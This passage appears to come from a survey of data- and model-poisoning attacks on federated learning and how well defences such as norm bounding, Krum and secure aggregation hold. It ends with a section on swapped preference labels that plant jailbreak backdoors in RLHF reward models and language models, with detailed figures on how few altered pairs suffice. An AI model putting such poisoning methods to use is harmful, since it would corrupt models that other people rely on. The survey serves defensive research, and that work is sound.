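| Images: attackers needed for the same high success over 100 rounds | 1% of clients | 20% of clients |
| Words: attackers needed for 50% average success over 100 rounds | 0.01% of clients (8) | 0.5% (400) or 2.5% (about 2,000) |

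The last cell has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its introduction says that the unscaled attack needed 400 of 80,000 clients, or 0.5 per cent, while its results section says 2.5 per cent. Scaling therefore reduced the number of attackers needed by a factor of either 50 or 250. The server would pick one of the eight scaling clients about once in 100 rounds on average, so a single scaled update must account for much of the scaled attack's success.

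Scaling the update did not harm main-task accuracy in the single-round tests. A scaled update could plant ten sentence endings at once, each with at least 90 per cent success, while main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Scaling also worked for a trigger backdoor. Without it, the model classified 10 per cent of marked images as birds, which is the share of birds in the data.

The attacker did not need to know the exact scaling factor. In the word task, success was already high with factors below 100, and a factor well above 100 did not ruin the model's accuracy.

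The server's choice of η affects how much of the gain to credit to scaling. In the image task, η = 1 gave each unscaled update only a tenth of the weight it would have in a plain average. This made it especially hard for unscaled attackers to plant the backdoor in a single round, although it also weakened the honest updates that would later erase it. The word task avoided this problem because η = 800 with 100 clients per round is close to a plain average.

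The unscaled attack also may not have been pure data poisoning, because the attacker, as the paper describes it, could change the learning rate and the number of training passes. If the attacker did so, the comparison mainly measures the effect of scaling. A client that could change only labels would probably have done no better than the unscaled attack.

### Boosting a single false label

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried scaling the malicious update, which they call boosting, in their experiment with ten clients and a picture of a sandal. Mislabelled copies of the picture had achieved nothing when the malicious client sent its update unscaled. When the client trained on the picture with the false label "sneaker" and multiplied its update by ten, the global model gave that label a probability of 0.63 in the second round, 0.93 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. The model still reached good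 accuracy on other pictures.

The two tests differ in more than scaling. In the unscaled test, the client trained on the copies together with its correctly labelled data, whereas in the boosted attack it trained on the false label alone. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried the simplest form of the combined attack, boosting the whole update of a client with poisoned data, and report that it harmed the global model's performance.

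A short calculation suggests why. Early in training, each client's update contains an ordinary learning step, u, that all the clients share. If the attacker's update is u + a, where a comes from the false label, boosting it by ten and averaging it with nine honest updates gives

(10(u + a) + 9u)/10 = 1.9u + a.

The model takes the step that the attacker wants but overshoots the ordinary step, u, by 90 per cent. It also receives at full strength any errors that the client picked up from its own small data set, which averaging would normally dilute. Late in training u is close to zero, and so is the overshoot. This may be why Bagdasaryan and colleagues could scale a whole update without hurting accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues say that this method is ineffective before the model has converged, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that it works in any round but works better near convergence.

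Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that boosting causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new, so the attacker must return in every round to maintain the error. They also say that boosting fails on large networks. The ten-client experiment shows that boosting is strong, but the malicious client took part in every round, so the experiment does not show how long the error would last after the attacker left.

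### Rare inputs without scaling

False labels can sometimes work in federated learning even if the attacker does not scale the model update. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, compared three versions of an attack on rare inputs. In one task, the attacker added photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck" to its CIFAR-10 data, and in another it added tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative. Both are data poisoning but not strictly label flipping, because the attacker added new examples instead of relabelling existing ones.

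In the data-only version, the attacker trained normally on a mixture of these examples and ordinary ones. In the second version, it also trained its model to stay close to the global one. In the third, it also scaled its update, but kept the update's length within a fixed limit. One attacker took part in every tenth round.

The data-only version planted the error without scaling the model update. Wang and colleagues found that the attack was weak when the attacker's data contained too few rare examples or only rare examples. They suggest that a poor mixture may explain why earlier data-only attacks failed. The attack was still fairly strong even when honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels.

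Changing the training or the update mainly helped the attack get past defences. The data-only version of the airplane attack succeeded when the server shortened long updates or took a kind of median. It mostly failed against Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum, which keeps several. The data-only version of the tweet attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. The two versions with altered training got past every defence tested once they were carefully tuned.

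Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the updates. Nothing limited the length of an update when the attacker changed only the data, and training on unfamiliar images tended to make it long enough for Krum to reject. Updates from attackers who also altered the training process stayed close to the global model. Krum could even strengthen such an attack, because once it selected the poisoned update it discarded all the honest ones, so the attacker did not need to scale up the update.

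Wang and colleagues say that model replacement requires a nearly converged model and near-perfect knowledge of details such as the number of clients and the size of their data sets. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' earlier results suggest looser requirements, since their attack worked with a wide range of scaling factors. An attacker who uses rare inputs and has many chances to take part in training may not need model replacement.

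### Few recent tests isolate the gain

Researchers still study scaling, but few recent experiments keep the flipped labels the same and vary only how the attacker alters the update. *SecureAFL* (2026) lists label flipping and scaling as separate attacks. Its scaling attack plants a trigger backdoor, while its label-flipping attack replaces every label according to a fixed list, so a difference between their results would reflect the data as well as the scaling.

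*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares label flipping with direct changes to the weights. The direct changes reduced three kinds of neural network to essentially random accuracy when the server did not remove outlying updates. Label flipping had little effect when it was limited to the middle of training, and more when it continued to the end. These results support the view that direct changes are more powerful, but the weight attack did not start from flipped labels.

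In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients assign random labels to a random selection of their examples. The paper describes this attack as often combined with model replacement. The combination makes sense because random labels are weak on their own, and replacement would impose the resulting bad model on everyone. However, the experiments compare defences, so they do not show how much scaling the update strengthens the attack.

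Herath and colleagues came closer with their edited photographs of faces and stop signs, but they varied only the local training objective, not the scaling factor. A quarter of the clients were also malicious, so averaging did not dilute their updates much, and scaling had little dilution to offset.

Comparing results across papers is also unreliable. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks in federated learning, lists large differences in experimental setup. In some papers the attacker appears in one round, and in others at regular intervals or in every round for a while. Papers also differ in whether the malicious clients all share one poisoned data set, and Dao and colleagues found that this has a large effect on attacks that alter the update. They also found programming errors. One attack became much less effective after they corrected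 how it processed images, and another had been tested on the same poisoned data used for training.

The claim that scaling makes an attacker 20 or more times as efficient thus still rests mainly on the 2018 experiments. The averaging formula gives good reason to expect a large gain when there are few attackers and the server accepts updates of any length. It is unclear how large the gain is for ordinary flips, such as dogs relabelled as cats, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker every image with the chosen pattern. Replacement should work just as quickly with dogs, but the honest clients would have many correctly labelled dog images, and training on these could undo it.

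### How long the error lasts

Scaling the update determines how far the model moves in the round of the attack. The effect afterwards depends on honest training, which changes an error in the global model in the same way however it got there. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack's success rate jumped to almost 100 per cent in the round of the attack, dropped, and then rose again before slowly fading.

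Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's low learning rate, which produced a model close to the existing one. Honest clients with higher learning rates soon moved away from the attacker's model, and most of the models around it did not contain the error. Later rounds often led back to a model that contained the error. A higher learning rate would avoid the drop but could make the attacker's update more unusual.

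In a word-prediction test of 10,000 rounds, backdoors that the attacker planted very early faded quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last. By then the honest updates were cancelling one another out and had less effect on the weights that held the backdoor. Even a backdoor that faded relatively quickly, which made the model predict "Jeep" after "like driving", kept working for more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

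Dao and colleagues found much greater persistence in their tests on text. The malicious clients, a tenth of the total, all took part in one round and replaced the global model after it had converged. The attack still succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time 200 rounds later. A tenth of the clients is a large share, but they attacked only once, so the result shows that a replaced model can keep an error for a long time without further attacks.

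Other attacks alter local training to make the error last, such as by concentrating it in weights that honest training rarely changes. Dao and colleagues classify these separately from model replacement, which strengthens the attack, and from methods that help an update escape detection. An attacker can combine these methods, but success at one aim does not imply success at the others.

### Strength makes an update conspicuous

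Multiplying an update by 100 makes it 100 times as long, so a server that can see individual updates can notice this by comparing their lengths. Norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a set length, also reduces the attacker's gain. Flipped labels alone usually don't make an update unusually long, as Jebreel and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) draws the same contrast for a model that predicts engine failures. Clients that swap the healthy and failing labels send updates of normal length. The paper also tests clients that reverse an honest update and multiply it by ten or by two. It calls the tenfold version "loud" and considers the twofold version close enough to the honest range to pass a simple length check. These clients flipped no labels before scaling, but multiplying an update changes its length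 by the same factor whatever data produced it.

Scaling changes the size of an update but not its direction, so a defence that compares the directions of the output-layer weights should still find the anomaly that flipped labels cause. The update's unusual size is a second warning sign.

A boosted update can be detected by more than its length. Bhagoji and colleagues' boosted update came from training on a single picture, so it changed fewer weights than the honest updates and had a narrower range of values. Its distance from the other updates was also unusual. When the researchers applied it alone to the global model, accuracy on ordinary pictures was always more than ten percentage points below the normal global model's, so a server with test images could have rejected it in every round.

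These checks require access to individual updates, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes their attack easier. They add that even a server that could see the updates would have to tolerate unusual ones, because clients with unusual data are the reason for using federated learning.

Attackers can also accept a weaker attack to make their update less unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues measured this trade-off with a version of their attack that avoided detection in almost every round. In the third round, the global model gave the false label a probability of 0.34 under this version and 0.93 under the conspicuous one. By the fourth round, the probabilities were 0.88 and 0.99, so the disguise delayed this attack by little more than one round of training.

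## How well do defences hold against the combined attack in realistic deployments?

A server that limits the length of each update removes most of what an attacker gains by scaling, with almost no downside. The limit does not change the update's direction, which comes from the flipped labels. In networks of millions of phones, where an attacker can probably control only a tiny share of the clients, such limits seem enough to protect overall accuracy. There is less evidence that they prevent errors on inputs the attacker chooses or protect systems with few clients.

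### Cutting an update back to length

Norm bounding sets a maximum length M and replaces each update u with

u / max(1, ‖u‖/M),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. An update shorter than M passes unchanged. A longer one shrinks to length M but keeps its direction.

Suppose the server averages ten updates with M = 3, and one client's update has length 1.5 after training on flipped labels. The table shows what that client gains by scaling its update.

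| Scaling factor γ | Length sent | Length after the limit | Effect on the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 15 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 150 | 3 | 0.3 |

Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a threshold M to length M, so scaling an update u can strengthen it by a factor of at most M/‖u‖. If M is twice ‖u‖, multiplying the update by 100 achieves no more than doubling it. The bound usually does not weaken the update of a client that only flips labels, because that update is about as long as an honest one. Norm bounding can therefore reduce the combined attack to little more than label flipping, but it cannot stop label flipping itself.

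The limit also applies to each round separately, so an attacker who takes part often can push the model in the same direction every time. Honest clients have to undo the damage in between. A lower limit restricts the attacker more, but it also shortens honest updates, which slows learning and gives clients with unusual data less influence.

### Sevens from thirty writers

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested norm bounding against a combined attack. The experiment used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each acting as one client with about 100 images, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker collected about 300 images of 7s from 30 of the writers, labelled them as 1s, trained on them alongside ordinary digits, and scaled the update to replace the global model. Unlike in the green-car experiment, honest clients could hold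 correctly labelled images from the attacked group.

With 30 clients per round, an attacker must scale its update by about 30 to replace the global model. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit and trained its model to stay within it. Under a limit of 3, the attacker's model could differ from the current global model by no more than 0.1 before scaling. The attacker therefore had to find a model very close to the current one that still classified these writers' 7s as 1s.

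One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to attackers making up 3.3 per cent of all clients. Honest updates mostly had a length below 2. Limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. The attack was much weaker when the attacker took part only once in ten rounds, which corresponds to 0.33 per cent of clients. It also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, because the model had to learn more exceptions and more honest clients held images that contradicted them.

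Adding noise made the limit of 5 more effective. After shortening the updates, the server adds a small random number to every weight. The noise probably hurts the attacker more than the honest clients, because many clients repair the damage to ordinary accuracy in each round but few restore the planted error. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's contribution to a result, but Sun and colleagues used much less noise than privacy requires. They give no rule for choosing the limit or the amount of noise, and they note that a better attack within the same limit may exist.

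### Weaker results on text

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and got similar results. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 88 per cent of the time after 300 rounds and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 94 to 92 per cent. A limit of 5 with added noise cut the attack's success rate to 16 per cent.

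The same defence was less effective on text. With a limit of 10, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time. On a task of classifying tweets as positive or negative, the attack succeeded 43 per cent of the time with a limit of 15, and adding noise reduced this to 35 per cent. These limits are not directly comparable, because the length of an honest update depends on the model and the task. For the same reason, a limit that works for digit recognition may not work for phone keyboards, where companies use federated learning most.

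Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that shortening updates and adding noise were less effective in their word-prediction task. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent of the clients in a single round (50 out of 1,000). Shortening and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Shortening weakened the attack more than noise did.

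The choice of examples may matter as much as the type of data. In Wang and colleagues' study of rare inputs, the airplane attack described earlier got past a limit on update length without any scaling. Sun and colleagues' attacker had a harder task, since 7s are common and honest clients could hold correctly labelled images from the same writers. Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting a backdoor can be computationally hard.

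### What secure aggregation hides

The server cannot shorten an update without measuring its length, which secure aggregation prevents. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every weight. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. If two clients' updates would change a weight by 4 and by 7, and their secret number is 50, they send 54 and −43. The server can add these to get the correct total, 11, but cannot recover the 4 or the 7.

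Sun and colleagues therefore consider attacks on the update even harder to counter under secure aggregation, which also disables most of the label-flipping detectors described earlier.

Shortening the total does not solve the problem because it leaves the direction unchanged. If the attacker's update is 100 times as long as each of the others, the total still points mostly in the attacker's direction. The clients' software could shorten each update before hiding it, but an attacker who has modified the software can skip that step. This limit would therefore constrain only attackers who already can't scale their updates.

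Cryptography offers a way to enforce the limit anyway. Each client publishes a commitment to its update, which hides the update and prevents the client from changing it later. The client also provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the hidden update has length at most M without revealing anything else about it. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing proofs of this type could guarantee the limit, but that making them efficient enough was still an open research problem. There has been progress since then. A 2026 paper on verifiable federated learning, discussed below, cites RiseFL, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to check constraints on each client's update.

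Noise is easier to use when updates are kept secret, because the server can add it to the total. Rules such as Krum are much harder to use, because they measure the distance between every pair of updates. Researchers have built versions that split each update among several parties or process it inside protected hardware, but these need a lot of computation.

### Would proof of correct training help?

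If clients can prove that their updates are short enough, they might also be able to prove that they trained correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) shows how far current methods go. Its protocol mainly guards against a dishonest server.

1. Each client publishes commitments to its update and sends the update itself to the server.
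2. The server adds up all the updates, after rescaling them to the same length, and measures how closely each one's direction matches the total.
3. It excludes updates that fall below a threshold and averages the rest.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it did all this correctly, without revealing the updates or which ones it excluded.

In the basic version of the protocol, clients prove nothing. An optional extension has each client prove that it rescaled its update to the standard length. This proof does not limit the original length, which the server restores before averaging, so a limit would need a further proof. The protocol does not check how a client produced its update.

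The protocol nevertheless handled flipped labels well. In tests on handwritten characters with 30 clients, of whom 10 to 40 per cent were malicious, it correctly classified every client as honest or malicious under label flipping. The model's accuracy generally stayed between about 81 and 83 per cent across the attacks tested, compared with 83.1 per cent without an attack. These results came from the filter in steps 2 and 3, which would have made the same decisions without any proofs. Lesaignoux and colleagues did not test flipped labels together with scaling. Because the filter compares only the directions of updates, it should give a scaled update the same score as an unscaled one. But if a patterned flip left an update's direction close enough to the others to pass the filter, the update would enter the average at its scaled length.

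A proof of correct training would have to cover much more. The client would commit to its data and then prove that its update is what the prescribed program produces from those data and the current global model. This would rule out scaling, extra weight on chosen examples, a different learning rate, a modified loss and direct edits to the weights, but not false labels. The program takes labels as given, so a client that trains correctly on false labels could still produce a valid proof.

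An attacker facing such proofs could only poison the data, within the limits described earlier. Preventing this would require someone to vouch for the data. A hospital laboratory could sign its test results, for example, but nobody can certify that a phone's owner meant what they typed.

Computing time and storage are another obstacle. Lesaignoux and colleagues needed minutes to generate and check their proofs, and hundreds of megabytes to store them, for a calculation far simpler than training a neural network. They consider this acceptable for a few organisations that share medical images, which take much longer to collect than to process. The same time and storage would be much harder to justify on a phone.

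### How many clients can an attacker control?

In most experiments, the attacker controls a tenth to a half of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would take 250 million phones. They suggest upper limits of 0.1 per cent of clients for attackers who change only data and 0.01 per cent for attackers who change the model update.

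The table applies these shares to a billion phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a device costs about 25 dollars, and the last column multiplies that cost by the number of phones.

| Share of clients | Phones | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |

An attacker who wants to change updates must do more than buy phones. They must also break the protections of each phone's operating system, or rent or build a network of hacked phones, and then avoid detection by antivirus and anti-abuse services. They would also need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with this much control over so many phones could make money more directly, by stealing passwords or committing advertising or bank fraud.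 An insider at the company might reach a large share of the clients, but could probably also reach the server, and would then not need malicious clients.

Changing data requires no access to the app's internals, so the four researchers allow ten times as many clients for it. Both limits come from surveys and expert discussions, including a 2020 Google workshop, not from counts of real attackers. Two of the researchers worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but were also assessing the security of a technology their employer uses.

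They also assume that the service keeps out fake clients. They say that if an attacker could register millions of false accounts, the company should fix that before using federated learning.

### Accuracy at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two types of attacker practical. One flips labels once, before training, without seeing the global model. The other controls the client software, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of its clients, and adapts its update each time. (These are threat models T4 and T5 in the paper's text, but its table swaps the numbers.) They tested the two attacks separately, so none of their malicious clients both flipped labels and manipulated the resulting update.

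The experiments used handwritten characters (FEMNIST) divided among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and shopping records (Purchase) among 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two datasets. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging, as reported in the paper's introduction.

| Data set | No attack | Flipped labels, 0.1% of clients | Changed updates, 0.01% of clients |
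|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Changing the update did more damage than flipping labels on every data set, with a tenth as many clients. However, the results section of the same paper gives different figures for FEMNIST, where flipped labels lowered the starting 82.3 per cent by about 5 points and changed updates lowered it by about 2. The two sets of FEMNIST figures differ on which attack was worse, so they are weak evidence for comparing the attacks.

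Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. For flipped labels, this seems right in terms of overall accuracy. For changed updates, the conclusion depends on their choice to report the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, which may come from before the attack struck. Their attacker multiplied its update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, and they note that one such update prevents any further learning. A company could benefit from the earlier model only if it noticed the damage and went back to a saved copy.

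The small number of clients per round also helped. With 0.01 per cent of clients malicious and 50 selected per round, the server would pick a malicious FEMNIST client about two or three times in 500 rounds. If it selected 1,000 clients per round, as large systems may, a malicious client would appear in about one round in ten, and the chance of 50 rounds without one would be less than 1 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds make this attack worse under plain averaging. A service that accepts updates of any length therefore remains exposed even to a very small number of attackers who control their software.

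### Long updates from flipped labels

The label-flipping attack in these experiments was stronger than the strict definition allows. Each malicious client pooled the data of all the malicious clients and added slightly altered copies, which gave it 20,000 to 50,000 examples, and then flipped the labels. An honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

The extra data have part of the effect of scaling, because they let an attacker lengthen an update without changing the software. A FEMNIST client passed through its data five times per round in batches of ten, so one with 20 examples took 10 gradient steps and one with 20,000 took 10,000. More steps can move the local model further, and Shejwalkar and colleagues confirmed that the update grew longer as the number of flipped examples rose.

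A cap on the number of examples per client removes this advantage. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider anything above 100 times the average unrealistic, partly because a phone has little time to train in each round. Within that limit, flipped labels had a negligible effect on overall accuracy under plain averaging, even when 10 per cent of clients were malicious. The app can enforce the cap, and an attacker cannot remove it without modifying the app.

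### Simple defences in large networks

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean. At the shares of malicious clients they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point under any of these defences. With 1 per cent of clients malicious, the loss was still below one point in most settings.

When attackers made up ten times the assumed share of clients and manipulated their updates over 5,000 rounds, norm bounding lost just under 5 points of accuracy at worst, and the other two rules lost none. The loss under norm bounding is consistent with the point that limiting the effect of each round does not limit the total effect over many rounds. But when 10 per cent of clients were malicious, trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding on FEMNIST, even though in theory it should tolerate that share.

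Norm bounding also needs by far the least computation of the three, because the server measures each update only once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients. In a test on CIFAR-10 without attackers, norm bounding matched plain averaging at 86.6 per cent accuracy, while Krum, which keeps only one update, reached 46.9 per cent.

These results offer some reassurance about the combined attack. A client that controls its update can send anything that a client with flipped labels and a scaling factor could send, so the combined attack is a special case of attacks on updates. Simple rules withstood update attacks designed to reduce overall accuracy as much as possible. Multiplying an update trained on ordinary flipped labels by a constant is unlikely to do better, although these results don't prove that no combination could.

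The results are much less reassuring about targeted errors, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only overall accuracy. They chose untargeted attacks partly because a company that does not know how accurate its model could have been may not notice a loss of a few points. In an appendix, they cite Wang and colleagues and accept that a simple label-flipping attack can plant a backdoor in a system with the best available defences. A model trained across a network of phones could therefore pass all their tests and still misclassify a rare phrase.

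### Few large clients

In cross-silo systems, where each client is a bank or a hospital, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. They simulated 50 organisations that all took part in every round and trained on their customers' data. A small share of the customers, either spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few, sent flipped labels. The effect was negligible in both cases, even under plain averaging, because the honest organisations or the honest customers heavily outnumbered the rest.

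They did not test changed updates in this setting. They argue that an attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained company system and stay there for a long time, or that a member would have to breach its contract and perhaps commit a crime. These obstacles make such attacks less likely, but the argument does not show what would happen if one occurred.

The experiment also covers dishonest customers, not a dishonest organisation. A member sabotaging the model could flip labels throughout its own data, and in a group of ten it would make up 10 per cent of the clients. As in the sketch experiment, it could do more damage if it held most of the examples of the attacked class. A limit of 0.1 per cent is meaningless with ten clients, so small consortia need defences that work when a tenth or more of the updates are false.

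### When attackers hold a fifth of the clients

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences at such higher shares. At least a fifth of the clients were malicious, and all clients took part in every round. They criticise Shejwalkar and colleagues for leaving the effect of larger groups of attackers unclear. (They also say that the earlier study covered only changes to the update, which is wrong, since half of it concerns flipped labels.)

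Norm bounding gave uneven protection. In the table, the success columns average seven attacks that aim to cause chosen errors, including label flipping, trigger backdoors and model replacement. The accuracy columns average eight attacks that change the update to damage the model's overall performance. The defence FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens them and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data.

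| Defence | Success, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 76.7% | 57.9% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Norm bounding | 75.6% | 54.5% | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% | 92.0% | 72.0% |

Norm bounding clearly helped against attacks on overall accuracy but, as expected, hardly reduced targeted errors. Attackers who control a fifth of the updates hardly need to scale them, so limiting their length does little to weaken the attack. The defences that did better against targeted errors also use the direction of updates or the distances between them. They require the server to see individual updates, which conflicts with secure aggregation.

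Averaged over the defences, ordinary label flipping succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on handwritten digits and 9.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4 and 57.3 per cent for model replacement. This difference can't be attributed to scaling alone, because model replacement planted a backdoor instead of confusing two whole classes. A simple trigger backdoor without scaling succeeded even more often, at 73.3 and 74.2 per cent. With this many attackers, the pattern in the false examples seems to matter more than the size of the update.

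Many of the defences were weaker when data was heterogeneous, meaning that clients held different mixes of classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for this setting, though their figures are slightly more encouraging. Multi-Krum still held the average success of targeted attacks below 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data. On handwritten digits, however, success rose to between 44 and 55 per cent, from under 20 per cent with similar clients. Since nearly all real systems have heterogeneous data, a defence tested only on similar clients may be less effective in deployment than its results suggest.

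Attacks on updates have also improved. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, report that malicious updates that stay consistent across rounds do more damage than earlier attacks and break eight defences, including norm bounding. Their opening experiment used one fake client for every five genuine ones. That ratio would require only 200 fakes in a system with 1,000 clients, but 200 million on a network of a billion phones, far above the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, point out that studies of defences use such different data and attack settings that it is hard to tell which results apply to a real system.

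### Is it worth controlling the software?

An attacker can take over the software of some clients or change the data of a larger number instead. If Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits are right, it could change the data of about ten clients for every one whose software it could control, so taking over the software is worthwhile only if it makes a client at least ten times as effective.

Without a limit on update length, one client that scaled its update could replace 20 unscaled clients in the image task of the 2018 experiments, and at least 50 in the word task. With a limit M, the advantage from scaling an update u shrinks to M/‖u‖. Sun and colleagues' effective limit of 3 would let a client with an update of length 1.5 double its influence, which is much less than a tenfold increase. Under norm bounding, an attacker would therefore do better to change the data on many phones than to take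 over the software on a few, at least if scaling were the only benefit of controlling the software.

Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that control over training can also help an update get past Krum and Multi-Krum, and it lets a client lie about its accuracy or its number of examples. How much these abilities help an attacker depends on the defence, and nobody seems to have measured their effect at shares as low as 0.01 per cent.

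The ratio also makes the effort of changing data look more certain than it is. Labels are easy to change when they come from ordinary use, such as typing or tapping a button, but reaching a million phones still requires a million cooperative, deceived or paid users. If the labels are stored inside the app, an attacker who can reach them can often reach the update too.

Fake clients could remove the difference in effort between flipping labels and manipulating updates. Xie, Fang and Gong note that an attacker can imitate many Android phones on one laptop, and the attacker chooses what software these clients run. If a service cannot tell them from real phones, the attacker can control both the labels and the updates with almost no effort. Checking that each client is a genuine phone running the genuine app would make this harder, but it would not prevent the phone's owner from supplying false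 labels.

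## Do flipped preference labels corrupt language models in the same way?

Swapped preference labels corrupt a reward model much as flipped labels corrupt any other classifier. In some experiments, a few hundred swaps were enough to corrupt it. The damage does not always reach the language model that learns from the reward model's scores. Swapped pairs are harder to find than flipped image labels because honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better.

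Developers use preference labels to teach a language model how to answer. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on these choices to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then writes answers and learns to produce ones that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

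### A classifier of answer pairs

A reward model is a two-class classifier whose input is a pair of answers. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as other classifiers. If the label favours A, the gradient of this loss with respect to d is P − 1, and flipping the label changes the gradient to P.

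| Score difference d | P(A preferred) | Gradient, true label | Gradient, swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.993 |

Training moves against the gradient, so the true label widens A's lead and the swapped label narrows it. When the model scores both responses equally, the swap exactly reverses the gradient. When the model already scores A two points higher, the swap reverses the gradient and makes it about seven times as large. In both cases the swap adds exactly 1 to the gradient, just as relabelling an image shifts the gradient by a fixed amount.

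Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It applies the same formula to the language model itself, using β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) as the score of answer A, where π(A) is the probability that the model gives it, π₀(A) is that probability before DPO training, and β is a constant. A swapped label therefore directly trains the language model to favour the answer that people rejected.

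### From the reward model to the language model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a dishonest annotator could make a model give harmful answers whenever a secret mark appeared in the prompt. They added the mark to some prompts in a set of about 42,500 comparisons and swapped the labels of those pairs. This is a trigger backdoor because the attacker changes the prompts as well as the labels. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had judged harmless.

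| Pairs altered | Ordinary prompts | Marked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Altering 0.5 per cent of the pairs, or 212 conversations, was enough to damage the reward model, and the damage did not show in its accuracy on ordinary prompts. But the final language model gave harmful answers to marked prompts only when the attacker had altered at least 5 per cent of the pairs. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were equally vulnerable.

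The table explains part of this gap. At 42.5 per cent accuracy, the reward model is closer to guessing than to rewarding harm consistently. With 5 per cent of pairs altered, its preferences on marked prompts are almost the reverse of its normal ones. The attacker also loses control of the answers in the second stage, when the language model writes them and the reward model scores them. The language model has to produce harmful answers to marked prompts by itself before it can learn that they score well, which seldom happens if only one prompt in 200 carries the mark. Consistent with this, the attack worked with 3 per cent of pairs altered when the second stage passed through the prompts twice, though less well than with 5 per cent and a single pass.

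The gap may be smaller when the attacker has a narrower goal. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed only labels and tried to promote or demote one particular answer. Their simplest method swaps the labels on comparisons involving the answers most similar to the target. With a 7-billion-parameter model and about 30,000 comparisons, swapping 0.3 per cent of the labels (about 90) achieved complete success against the reward model, even though the model had originally ranked the promoted answer lowest. Many answers in this data set were nearly identical, so a few swaps could reverse most of the evidence about the target.

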